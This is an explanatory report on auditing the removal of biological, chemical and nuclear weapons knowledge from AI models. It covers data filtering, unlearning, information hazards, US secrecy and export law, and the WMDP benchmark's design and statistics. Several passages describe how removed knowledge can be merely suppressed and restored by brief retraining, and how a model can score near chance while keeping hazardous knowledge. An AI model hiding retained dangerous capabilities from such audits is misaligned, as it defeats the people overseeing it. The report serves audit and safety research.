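# Handling hazardous information when auditing the removal of weapons knowledge from AI models

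## Why testing for dangerous knowledge is itself dangerous

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text in large collections of documents, many from the internet. Some of that text is relevant to making biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that has learned it may explain it to anyone who asks. Several developers therefore try to build models that lack this knowledge. Knowledge removal means any method intended to do this, whether the developer keeps the material out of the training data or alters the model afterwards.

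Somebody then has to check that the removal worked. Whether the checker is the company's own safety team, an outside firm or a government laboratory, they have to ask the model about the knowledge that was meant to be removed and recognise a correct answer. This requires people who have that knowledge and, usually, a file that contains it.

### How developers keep weapons knowledge out of a model

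In filtering, the developer screens documents before training and removes those on dangerous subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter. The researchers had an AI model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, then searched the whole training collection for those terms. More than 90% of the documents had too few matches to be flagged and were kept. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained to tell sensitive biology from ordinary biology, which removed any document that scored above a threshold. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had flagged, about 8% of the main collection.

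How well filtering the training data works depends on the model and the filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained pairs of models with and without filtering and tested them on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related science. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing alone scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They found that leaving out viral proteins weakened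 the models on viral tasks and hardly affected other tasks, but that further training on the excluded sequences restored the lost performance for at most about 80 dollars of computing time.

To make a finished model unlearn something, the developer assembles a "forget" collection of examples and adjusts the model until it no longer shows the knowledge in them. One basic technique reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the forget collection worse instead of better. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model has no record to delete, as a database would, because each document's influence is spread faintly across the whole model. The reliable way to undo that influence is to train a new model without the document, and even then the new model may produce similar content, since these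 systems generalise beyond what they have read. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that a model may rebuild a removed weapons capability from harmless knowledge that it kept.

So an auditor cannot settle the matter by inspecting the training data, and has to question the model instead. Few outsiders would get to see the data anyway. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

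### Why a refusal proves nothing

Most people who ask a chatbot about weapons get a refusal, because developers train models to decline such requests and add classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, these layers guard against dangerous outputs but "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model". A refusal therefore doesn't show how much the model contains about the subject.

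A wrong answer is only slightly better evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports unlearning methods that reduce accuracy on the forgotten material to 0% while the model remains fully restorable. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) concludes that tests of output alone can systematically overestimate success. Both papers deal with unlearning in general, and weapons knowledge could behave differently, but an experiment closer to the subject had similar results. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) confined virology, nuclear physics and other sensitive fields to separate, deletable compartments of a model. Deletion resisted later retraining about as well as filtering did. The unlearning method they tried for comparison only suppressed the knowledge, and a small amount of further training restored it.

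A careful auditor therefore wants a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, questions that can be answered only with the removed knowledge, and perhaps a recovery test, which is an attempt to restore the knowledge, usually by further training. Each of these is more dangerous to keep than the public model.

### The most relevant test is the most hazardous document

An auditor can't show that a model has lost dangerous knowledge without specifying what that knowledge is. Barez and colleagues write that unlearning depends, among other things, on accurately identifying the target knowledge, and an audit depends on this just as much. Broad questions are safe to ask but show almost nothing about whether the removal worked, because a model that has lost its weapons knowledge should still be able to pass a virology exam. Questions closer to what a weapon-maker would need are better at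 distinguishing a model that has lost the knowledge from one that still has it, but they would also do more harm if they leaked.

The questions that best test a model for dangerous knowledge also tend to be the most hazardous to compile. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) suggest that information is most hazardous when it gives a capacity for harm well beyond what is already widely available, and that in a project with many parts, the parts that are hardest to discover carry the greatest risk. An auditor would choose questions by nearly the same criteria, because testing for facts that are easy to find online reveals little about whether a model adds to the danger. The finished file of questions and answers then gathers material from a scattered literature into a short, ordered list that experts have checked.

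The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by what is communicated. Specific data, such as a blueprint, create a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details, because a capable reader may work them out, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can create an attention hazard, because someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible routes, and pointing to the promising ones shortens the search.

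That last hazard matters most for an audit because deleting the answers doesn't remove it. A list of test topics still shows what experts worry about, as does a filter's list of blocked terms. Lewis and colleagues cite historical accounts that lend some support to this concern. In one, the international repudiation of biological weapons suggested to Japan that Western powers thought them useful. In another, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. These cases show that adversaries have used other people's fears as a guide to what to pursue, but they don't measure how much a topic list would help anyone.

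### The life of a test item

The problem is easier to see with a harmless, invented secret. Suppose a pottery earns its living from a red glaze, and an AI company mistakenly trained a model on the pottery's notes. The company says it has since removed the method from the model, and the pottery hires an auditor to check. The whole secret is that the red appears only if the potter holds the cooling kiln at 780 °C for forty minutes.

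The auditor first writes a test item with a question (at what temperature, and for how long, should the potter hold the kiln as it cools?), a reference answer, and a note telling the grader to accept anything within 20 degrees. A rival could learn from the question alone that the trick lies in the cooling. The grading note reveals more than the notebook did, because it includes how much error the method tolerates. At this stage the writer and any reviewers see the secret, and the control is to choose them carefully and let each see only part of the set. The auditor could instead write a proxy question about less dangerous knowledge that stands in for the secret, such as how cooling affects glazes generally. This would be safer, but a model could pass using textbook knowledge.

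Storage exposes the item to system administrators and to anyone who breaks in or inherits a backup. Encryption, short access lists and storing answers separately from questions all help. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) advised the US government's AI testing centre to develop the cybersecurity for such evaluations alongside the methods, to reduce information hazards.

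Next the auditor sends the question to the model. If the model runs on the servers of the company being audited, staff may see the question or logs may record it. The company could then patch that one gap, or the question could end up in future training data, and it would no longer be a valid test. The company can promise not to keep the question. Running the model on the auditor's own machine is a stronger control, but it gives an outsider the company's most valuable asset. Anthropic faced a related problem when it built a classifier for nuclear topics with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency had to keep certain information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. So Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and let the agency check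 the scores. No secret question had to leave the government, but this tested a classifier rather than whether a model had lost knowledge.

Nobody can read the model's reply in advance. If the removal failed, the reply contains the hazardous information, possibly in more detail than the auditor had. Anyone who sees the screen is then exposed to it, and any monitoring system that records the traffic keeps a copy. Using an isolated computer limits this exposure, as does restricting replies to a number or a letter. A question that explains too much may also draw a right answer from a model that had lost the method. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt.

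Grading requires a person who knows the answer, or a second AI model that compares the reply with the reference answer. If that model belongs to another company, the item reaches a third organisation. The auditor can limit this exposure by vetting graders and running the grading program on its own machine. Logging is easier to overlook. Testing software commonly records the question, reply and score together, which undoes the separation the auditor arranged in storage, and the log may outlive the project. The auditor can encrypt the log and delete it early, or keep only the scores, but then nobody can recheck a disputed grade.

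The rivals also read the final report. A finding such as "The model failed on cooling and passed on clay" contains no temperatures, but they can learn from it where to look and which model to ask. The control is to review the report before publication and omit some findings or make them less specific.

If a model answers a question about weapons incorrectly, the knowledge may be gone or merely suppressed. To find out which, an auditor could train a copy of the model on material closely related to the removed information and ask again. If the copy then answers correctly, the auditor has a model with the dangerous knowledge.

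An audit can leak hazardous information in four places. The owner of the test material (the questions, reference answers, grading guides and texts) knows what it contains and can judge in advance how harmful a theft would be. The model's answers are unpredictable and may contain information that no one on the team has assessed. A model that has regained the removed knowledge is the worst thing to lose, because a thief can keep asking it follow-up questions. It is also the easiest to copy without anyone noticing. The published result contains the least detail, but anyone can read it, and it can't be recalled.

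Restored models already exist. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic group that left certain viral genomes out of the training data of an openly released genome model. Within a few weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on data of that kind. Building a filter for harmful documents can also create hazardous text. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples of such documents, so they generated some by having a version of Claude without refusals answer the WMDP questions on weapons.

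### What secrecy can hide

Withholding all hazardous information can limit who works on countermeasures and let errors go uncorrected for longer, as a case from biology shows. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal let them publish without the genetic sequence because no countermeasure existed. Lewis and colleagues recount that this restricted who could work on a treatment, and that when other laboratories eventually received the organism, their tests contradicted the claims that the sequence was new and that existing antitoxins failed.

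An audit with hidden questions can fail in the same way, and the failure is harder to notice. A question may have the wrong reference answer or wording that gives the answer away, and the score will look official whether it is high or low. O'Brien and colleagues could examine how models exploit shortcuts in the WMDP questions because they had access to the questions. A secret test may also test for the wrong things. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that lists of named pathogens can give an unwarranted sense of security, and they recommend testing for capabilities instead. An outsider who never sees the topics cannot tell which approach the auditor took.

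Trying to hide information can even draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable, and Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute over whether something should have been published shows everyone what to look for. Both observations are stronger arguments against late or clumsy secrecy than against secrecy in general. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by deciding what will stay private before writing the first question.

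RAND, an American research organisation, assesses possible information hazards in its own biosecurity work under its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). Researchers do this before a project starts, again by its midpoint, and at the end. They rate probability and impact on five-point scales, and a high rating can mean withholding methods or data or, in rare cases, stopping the project. The framework relies heavily on self-regulation, which is awkward where the people who decide what to withhold also wrote the test. Its remedy is an independent review body. In an audit, an independent reviewer could catch a bad question without publishing it, but one more person would have seen the test.

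## Which weapons knowledge is secret by law

An auditor can choose what to keep private only where the law doesn't already require secrecy. In the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based, nuclear law controls the information itself, whoever produced it, while the laws on biological and chemical weapons mainly control materials and conduct and leave most of the science open. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons design could therefore be a crime even if the same method is lawful for virology.

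### Nuclear knowledge is "born secret"

In the United States, nuclear weapons information is secret by law without anyone having to classify it. Most other state secrets become secret only when an authorised official judges that their release would damage national security and classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or moved it to another category. Congress created the category in 1946 to continue the Manhattan Project's strict wartime controls, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".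 When the government relied on this theory in court, it didn't have to show that anyone had ever classified the information or taken it from the government, as Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'*.

Read literally, the definition covers much of the physics behind civilian power stations. The Department of Energy narrows it in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Officials presume that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps of material production are Restricted Data. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the department's classification director rules on it, and the director can't classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. An auditor can therefore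 ask a model about reactor physics in almost any setting, but can't be as free with questions that would show whether it has lost knowledge of weapons design.

The rule is less absolute for information that private people produce without a government contract. The Department of Energy may classify it as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary does so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. This fits awkwardly with "born secret", because the information's status is unclear until one of them signs. What a company's model writes during the company's own tests would normally count as private information, unless it was produced under a government contract.

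Under the same rule, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, and people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm whether something in the open literature is classified or technically accurate, since doing so can cause further damage. This makes grading a model's answers difficult. If an outside firm shows an alarming chatbot answer to a cleared expert, a specialist whom the government has vetted and authorised to see classified information, the expert may know whether the answer is right but can't tell the firm.

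### What the *Progressive* case left open

The courts have had one prominent chance to examine the "born secret" theory. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check its accuracy. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Milwaukee, granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication of the disputed material until the court reached a final decision.

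Warren accepted that some of the information was already public. But he found that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources, and that recognising and combining the relevant facts had taken expertise. He didn't think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by avoiding dead ends. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe press freedom, which a later court could restore, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. But this argument favours the censor whenever someone can describe a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely. Warren wrote that wise and patriotic people could hold opposite opinions on the case.

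The defendants returned to the district court and argued that "the secret is out" because the key concepts were by then in the public domain. According to EBSCO's account, the government eventually dropped the case after others published the information, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979. As a result, no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make privately produced information secret from the start, or on how much rearranging of public facts turns them into Restricted Data.

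### Could a model's answers or weights be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that if a model's output contains instructions for building a nuclear bomb, it may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model pieced them together from public sources. They suggest that the weights of an openly released model, the numbers that encode what it has learned, might also be "born secret" if the public could retrieve the nuclear information from them. If the developer could stop a model from revealing the information, perhaps only its outputs would count as Restricted Data.

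These arguments come from commentators. Zhang and Henderson cite no ruling that applies the Act to an AI model, and they acknowledge that the *Progressive* decision isn't binding. The department's rule gives the arguments some support because it defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. The requirement for a written decision on private information counts against them. It is also hard to say what weights "contain" because, as Bogen and colleagues explained, each training document's influence is spread faintly across the whole model.

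If courts did adopt a test of what the public can retrieve, a model that had truly lost the information would pass, but one that only suppressed it might not. An auditor who recovered the suppressed information might then possess Restricted Data.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the more basic objection that a model which never had access to nuclear secrets has none to protect. She may be right about what current models know, but this doesn't settle the legal question. Morland said he had no secret sources either, but Warren still found Restricted Data in his article.

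### Biology relies on contracts and restraint

No American statute makes biological weapons knowledge secret from the moment it exists. The government can classify some of it under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which covers the development, production and use of weapons of mass destruction. But the order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It also bars officials from classifying basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. If a university virologist with no government ties writes a paper that alarms biosecurity experts, officials can't use the order to classify it.

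Other rules fill part of the gap. US law restricts who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but it does not restrict knowledge about them. Research funders can require institutions to review risky experiments and plan how to communicate the results, or lose funding. Journals can ask authors to leave out details, as happened with the botulinum sequence. None of these rules prevents someone without a grant from publishing on a personal website. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated this problem in 1979, when it suggested in its brief in the *Progressive* case that recombinant DNA might one day reveal means of destruction that ought not to be published.

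An auditor of biological knowledge can therefore hire almost any competent specialist, of any nationality, subject to the export rules described below. The main protection for the questions is a confidentiality agreement. If a grader breaks it, the owner can sue for damages, which is a weak remedy once the file is circulating. The government can classify a set of questions under the executive order if a federal agency commissioned it, but not if a company commissioned it for its own use.

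### Chemistry and the rules on exports

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, but it doesn't make chemistry secret. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, in a quantity that fits that use. Three lists of chemicals determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. The convention also forbids helping anyone do what it prohibits, but much of the relevant science remains in textbooks, patents and journals, partly because it overlaps with research on pesticides and medicines.

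Export controls come closer to regulating knowledge. The United States restricts exports of listed chemicals, pathogens and equipment, and of some of the technical information needed to develop or produce them. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Letting the person read a document or explaining the technology aloud can count as a release. Permanent residents and people with refugee protection don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. Whether anyone needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

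Published information falls outside these rules, as does most fundamental research intended for publication. A public question set is usually exempt. A restricted question set (unclassified test material that its owner shares only with vetted people) may not be, particularly if its reference answers include unpublished practical know-how from specialists. Facts copied from journals stay exempt, but somebody has to separate them from the rest. A company that hires chemists or biologists to write such a set needs to check the citizenship of the writers and graders and the locations of its servers and their administrators. It may need a license if a British grader works in California or an American contractor emails a file to London.

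Other governments can apply their export rules in the same way. In 2012 Dutch officials required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent a paper on transmissible bird flu to an American journal. The manuscript was unclassified and he intended to publish it, which shows how uncertain the exemption for research can be.

### Who may see classified tests, and where

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. In the United States, an agency or approved employer has to sponsor the applicant, who normally has to be a citizen. The holder also needs a specific reason to see each item, which officials call "need to know". A clearance alone therefore doesn't entitle a chemist to read test questions about nuclear weapons, and it may not entitle a nuclear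 physicist who is working on something else.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires people to be trained to recognise and handle Restricted Data before they get access to it. Private firms can hold it under an access permit from the Department of Energy. If a permit holder produces something that might be Restricted Data but isn't sure, it must mark it as Confidential Restricted Data (*10 C.F.R. § 1016.19*). The department also publishes the *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2026) to help reviewers spot possible Restricted Data, but the list warns that it can't be used to determine what is actually classified. An AI company could screen its questions against such a list, but would still need a person trained in classification to judge the doubtful ones.

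Classified work must also take place in an approved location. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises the classification system, and its rule *Classified National Security Information* (2010) has separate provisions for storage areas, networks and technical security. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models* (2024) reported that the Pentagon was still drafting a classification guide for language models in February 2024. ISOO (2026) has told agencies that staff may not enter classified information into AI systems that connect to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to other environments without the required accreditation.

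A government tester therefore can't send a secret question to a company's ordinary online service. Testers have to run the model in a secure facility. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA tested Claude in a top secret environment. A company that wants such an audit has to hand over its model or install it on government machines, and few of its own engineers may be able to watch.

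The US government also requires people to protect some information that isn't classified, called controlled unclassified information. Reading it requires a lawful government purpose but not a clearance. The ban on unapproved AI systems covers this information too. The category includes only information that the government holds or that others create for it, so a company can't give its own private question set this legal protection just by labeling it that way.

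### When harmless questions become sensitive together

Officials can classify a collection of information even if every item in it is unclassified. The Obama administration's order allows this when the collection reveals a connection that the separate items don't, and that connection meets the standard for classification. The Department of Energy's rule for Restricted Data distinguishes two cases. In classification by association, a few unclassified facts produce a classified statement when someone combines them in a particular way. In classification by compilation, a large number of often similar items need protection because their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value.

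Selection, arrangement and completeness also make a question set useful to an auditor. A hundred questions, each answerable from a different public paper, could together cover every hard step in a process. A reader would learn little from any one of them, but the full set would show what to study. Warren made a similar point about Morland's article when he stressed the skill it took to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

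Under the department's rule, officials never mark individual paragraphs in a document classified by compilation, so the markings on a full question set wouldn't show which questions could circulate on their own. An auditor who hopes to share some of them should get separate decisions on small batches before assembling the full set. The same concern applies to prompts. In a December 2025 policy, since archived, the Department of Energy told staff to keep prompts within an AI tool's data limits, both individually and in aggregate. A series of questions that are harmless on their own could therefore break that rule if typed into the same chat.

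A critique hosted by FAS disputes the principle, arguing that if a collection reveals a secret, some of its items were already secret and officials should have classified them individually. Classifying items individually would give auditors clearer rules, but officials would have to foresee every dangerous combination.

Applying the principle can also hide information the public ought to know. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon withdrew 25 years of unclassified weapons-testing reports from its public website, because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into profiles of American weaknesses. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren objecting that hiding reports of malfunctions could cost service members their lives. Both concerns are reasonable, but outsiders can no longer read the reports to weigh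 them. A company could give the same reason for publishing nothing from an embarrassing audit.

### What private testers risk

Someone who asks a model about nuclear weapons may not recognise Restricted Data in the answer, and can't lawfully be shown the secret material they would need to check. The most serious risk comes from passing the answer on. *Communication of Restricted Data* (42 U.S.C. § 2274) applies whether or not the person obtained the data lawfully. Someone who discloses it with reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. If they intend that harm or help, the maximum sentence is life in prison.

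Congress does not seem to have been targeting testers who report a dangerous answer to the developer in good faith. Still, Zhang and Henderson observe that Judge Warren more or less inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from how harmful the article was. They suggest that courts could treat AI developers the same way, especially those who have publicly warned that their models might pose such risks. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would penalise companies for warning the public, which is a good reason for courts to reject it.

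Cleared experts and government contractors face an additional offence under *42 USC 2277*, even after they leave the job. They commit it if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone they have reason to believe isn't authorised to receive it. The prosecution doesn't have to show that they expected harm, so an ordinary conversation with a client could be an offence. The maximum penalty is a fine of $12,500, much lower than for the main offence.

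For biology and chemistry, American criminal law depends more on purpose. It is a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that they use it in a violent crime, or knowing that they plan to. An honest audit has no such aim. British law is stricter about possession. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Parliament has specified that academic research and journalism can qualify, but it didn't name commercial auditing, so a private firm in London would be wise to get legal advice before saving a model's answers.

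Existing safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith testers, mostly cover other risks. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for responsible testing. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. Neither would excuse a breach of the Atomic Energy Act, because a company can waive only its own claims and the Justice Department's policy covers a different statute. The Act's offences of communicating and disclosing Restricted Data contain no exception for safety testing.

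Zhang and Henderson propose that the federal government set thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions and tell developers how to test for them. They note that informal conversations with officials might work for a few large companies, but smaller ones need a clear procedure. Their proposal would give testers someone to ask, but not immunity. A private auditor with neither has good reason to leave questions about weapons design to the government and test only the related unclassified science.

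## Tests with public stand-in questions

Like that private auditor, most researchers who study knowledge removal keep to unclassified science and test knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Some test knowledge much further from it. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) include experiments on MUSE, a test of whether a model can forget Harry Potter books and BBC News articles. Questions about Harry Potter don't need to be kept secret, and such a test can show that a removal method has some effect. It is weak evidence about weapons knowledge, though, because biology lacks the clear boundaries of a set of novels. A model learns the science behind a biological weapon from textbooks and papers that also teach it medicine.

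### How experts wrote and screened WMDP

Researchers who want something closer usually turn to WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the multiple-choice set on which Anthropic's researchers tested their filter. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, or roughly $55 each. They complained that companies and governments kept their own tests private, which left outside researchers without a way to measure removal.

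The writers divide knowledge into three bands. The first is general science, which a model should keep, and the last is weapons knowledge itself, which nobody should publish. The middle band is expert knowledge that brings a reader closer to a weapon without amounting to one, and all the questions come from it. The writers looked for precursors of the dangerous knowledge, components of it, and neighbours, which are questions on a sensitive topic that stop just short of the sensitive part. For the pottery's red glaze, a precursor question might be about the experiments that led to it, a component question might be about controlling a kiln's temperature, and a neighbouring question might be about a similar glaze whose recipe is already in books.

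The writers chose topics by drawing up threat models, accounts of how an attacker would proceed, and wrote questions that an attacker might face at each stage. They favoured knowledge mainly useful for attack, because removing knowledge of biosafety procedures would make a model less useful to honest laboratories. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality.

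The team also screened the questions for hazards, dropping a question as soon as any expert flagged it as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped check the set against the export rules described in the previous section. Li and colleagues still acknowledge that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". They published the names of its categories and the number of questions in most of them, and this kind of topic list can create an attention hazard.

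WMDP had 4,157 questions at launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's post *The WMDP Benchmark*. It now has 3,668: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. *ICCU* (2026) gives the same split. Because more than half of the questions are about cybersecurity, an average over the whole set is a rather poor measure of knowledge about biological or chemical weapons. Chemistry gets the least attention. Li and colleagues measured chemical knowledge but didn't try to remove it, because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) also leaves out chemistry.

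WMDP has no nuclear section. Li and colleagues don't explain why, but secrecy law is a plausible reason. Their method depends on experts who can judge whether each question is safe to publish. For nuclear weapons design, only cleared experts know which questions are safe, and they may not tell outsiders. Writers without clearances would have to guess, and a wrong guess might put Restricted Data on a public website. They could avoid that risk by asking only about reactor physics, but a model is supposed to keep that knowledge after the removal.

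Unlearning also requires texts for the model to forget. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers that the question writers had drawn on, collected from PubMed, a public index of biomedical literature. They list the search terms that produced the cybersecurity collection, but for biology they list neither the papers nor the keywords that kept sensitive topics out of the companion collection of harmless biology, which they released. Anyone can already read the individual papers, so limiting access to the biology collection can protect only the selection. Protecting the selection is still useful, for the same reason that officials sometimes classify a compilation of unclassified facts.

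### The check on 122 withheld questions

A proxy is useful only if a model's score on it tracks what the model knows about the hazardous material itself. During WMDP's screening, experts judged 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept them as a private test, which provides a way to check this.

They then needed a model that had unlearned something, so they developed RMU, which adjusts a model to reduce the loss L = L_forget + α × L_retain. The first term measures how far the model's internal signals on the forget texts are from an arbitrary, greatly enlarged pattern. Reducing it pushes those signals towards nonsense that later layers can't use. The second term measures how far the signals on ordinary Wikipedia text have moved from the original model's, and α sets the weight of this term.

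On the public biology questions, RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, and that of Yi-34B, a larger model, from 75.3% to 30.7%. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, hardly changed (58.1% to 57.1%). Li and colleagues then gave the withheld questions to Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning, and each version scored about as well on them as on the public ones. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

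The result supports a modest version of that claim. A fall of about thirty points is far too large to be chance, even on 122 questions, so when RMU removed most of what the public questions test, it also removed much of what the withheld ones test. But the comparison covers only two versions of one small model and one removal method, and that method removed basic knowledge as well. On MMLU's virology questions, which are at the level of an introductory course, Zephyr fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what it would have scored by guessing. A model that had lost introductory virology was unlikely to have kept advanced virology.

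Public scores may become a poorer guide to performance on the withheld questions as removal methods improve. Li and colleagues regard the lost virology knowledge as a defect and hope that later methods will be more precise. A more precise method would remove what is in the forget texts and leave related knowledge intact. By design, WMDP covers only knowledge related to the most dangerous material, so that material could survive the removal. Someone would have to repeat the check for each new method.

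The withheld questions are also closely related to the public ones, since the same people wrote them for the same benchmark and the screeners removed them only at the end. Li and colleagues don't say whether the forget texts included the papers that the withheld questions were based on. If they did, the check was easier to pass than it looks. Either way, the 122 questions extend the evidence slightly beyond the public set, but not to the detailed weapons knowledge that the question writers avoided from the start.

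### What a score near 25% can hide

Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses at random should get 25% right on average. On 122 questions, the standard error of that score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 122), or 3.9 percentage points. Such a model would score within 7.7 points of 25%, or roughly 17% to 33%, in about 95% of tests. An auditor would have to treat any score in that range as consistent with guessing.

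Suppose the model can still answer a tenth of the 122 questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25, or 32.5%. That is just inside the range for guessing alone, so the model would pass about half the time. The score also doesn't show which twelve or so questions the model can still answer. If they cover the steps that are hardest to look up, the removal has missed the most important knowledge.

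With more questions, the same model would pass much less often, about one time in twelve on the 408 chemistry questions and almost never on the 1,273 biology questions. On the biology set, the range expected from guessing ends at about 27.4%. Li and colleagues call RMU's public results near random, but its 31.2% on biology is above that range. One would expect that score from a model that still knew about 8% of the answers, down from about 52% before unlearning. On 122 questions, 31.2% would have fallen within the guessing range.

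These estimates assume that the model either knows an answer or picks at random, but real models fall somewhere between the two. A model that could rule out one wrong option on every question, and knew nothing else, would score 33%. The remaining margin over chance might therefore come from weapons knowledge, general scientific sense, or clues in the wording of the options, and a WMDP score can't be used to tell which.

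A very low score should also worry an auditor, since a model can hardly get 10% on a long four-option test unless it identifies the right answers and avoids them. Researchers treat low scores inconsistently. Li and colleagues mark lower scores as better, as does any ranking that rewards the lowest number. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, more sensibly aim for 25%. *UnlearningSoup* complicates matters further by combining biology and cybersecurity into one figure, the square root of the average of their squared accuracies. A model with 30% in biology and 19% in cybersecurity therefore gets about 25%, the same as a model with 25% in both.

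### How a model can pass and still have the knowledge

A developer can tune the removal to the test without meaning to cheat. Li and colleagues did not train RMU on the WMDP questions, but the biology texts they used for unlearning were the papers the questions were based on. Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions both to help build their filter and to test it. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, save several versions of a model during unlearning and keep the one with the lowest accuracy on the forget set, provided that its general score hasn't dropped too far. These choices are reasonable in a research project that needs some way to measure progress, but they mean that the score partly reflects how well the method fits WMDP's topics. A weapon-maker's questions may fall outside those topics.

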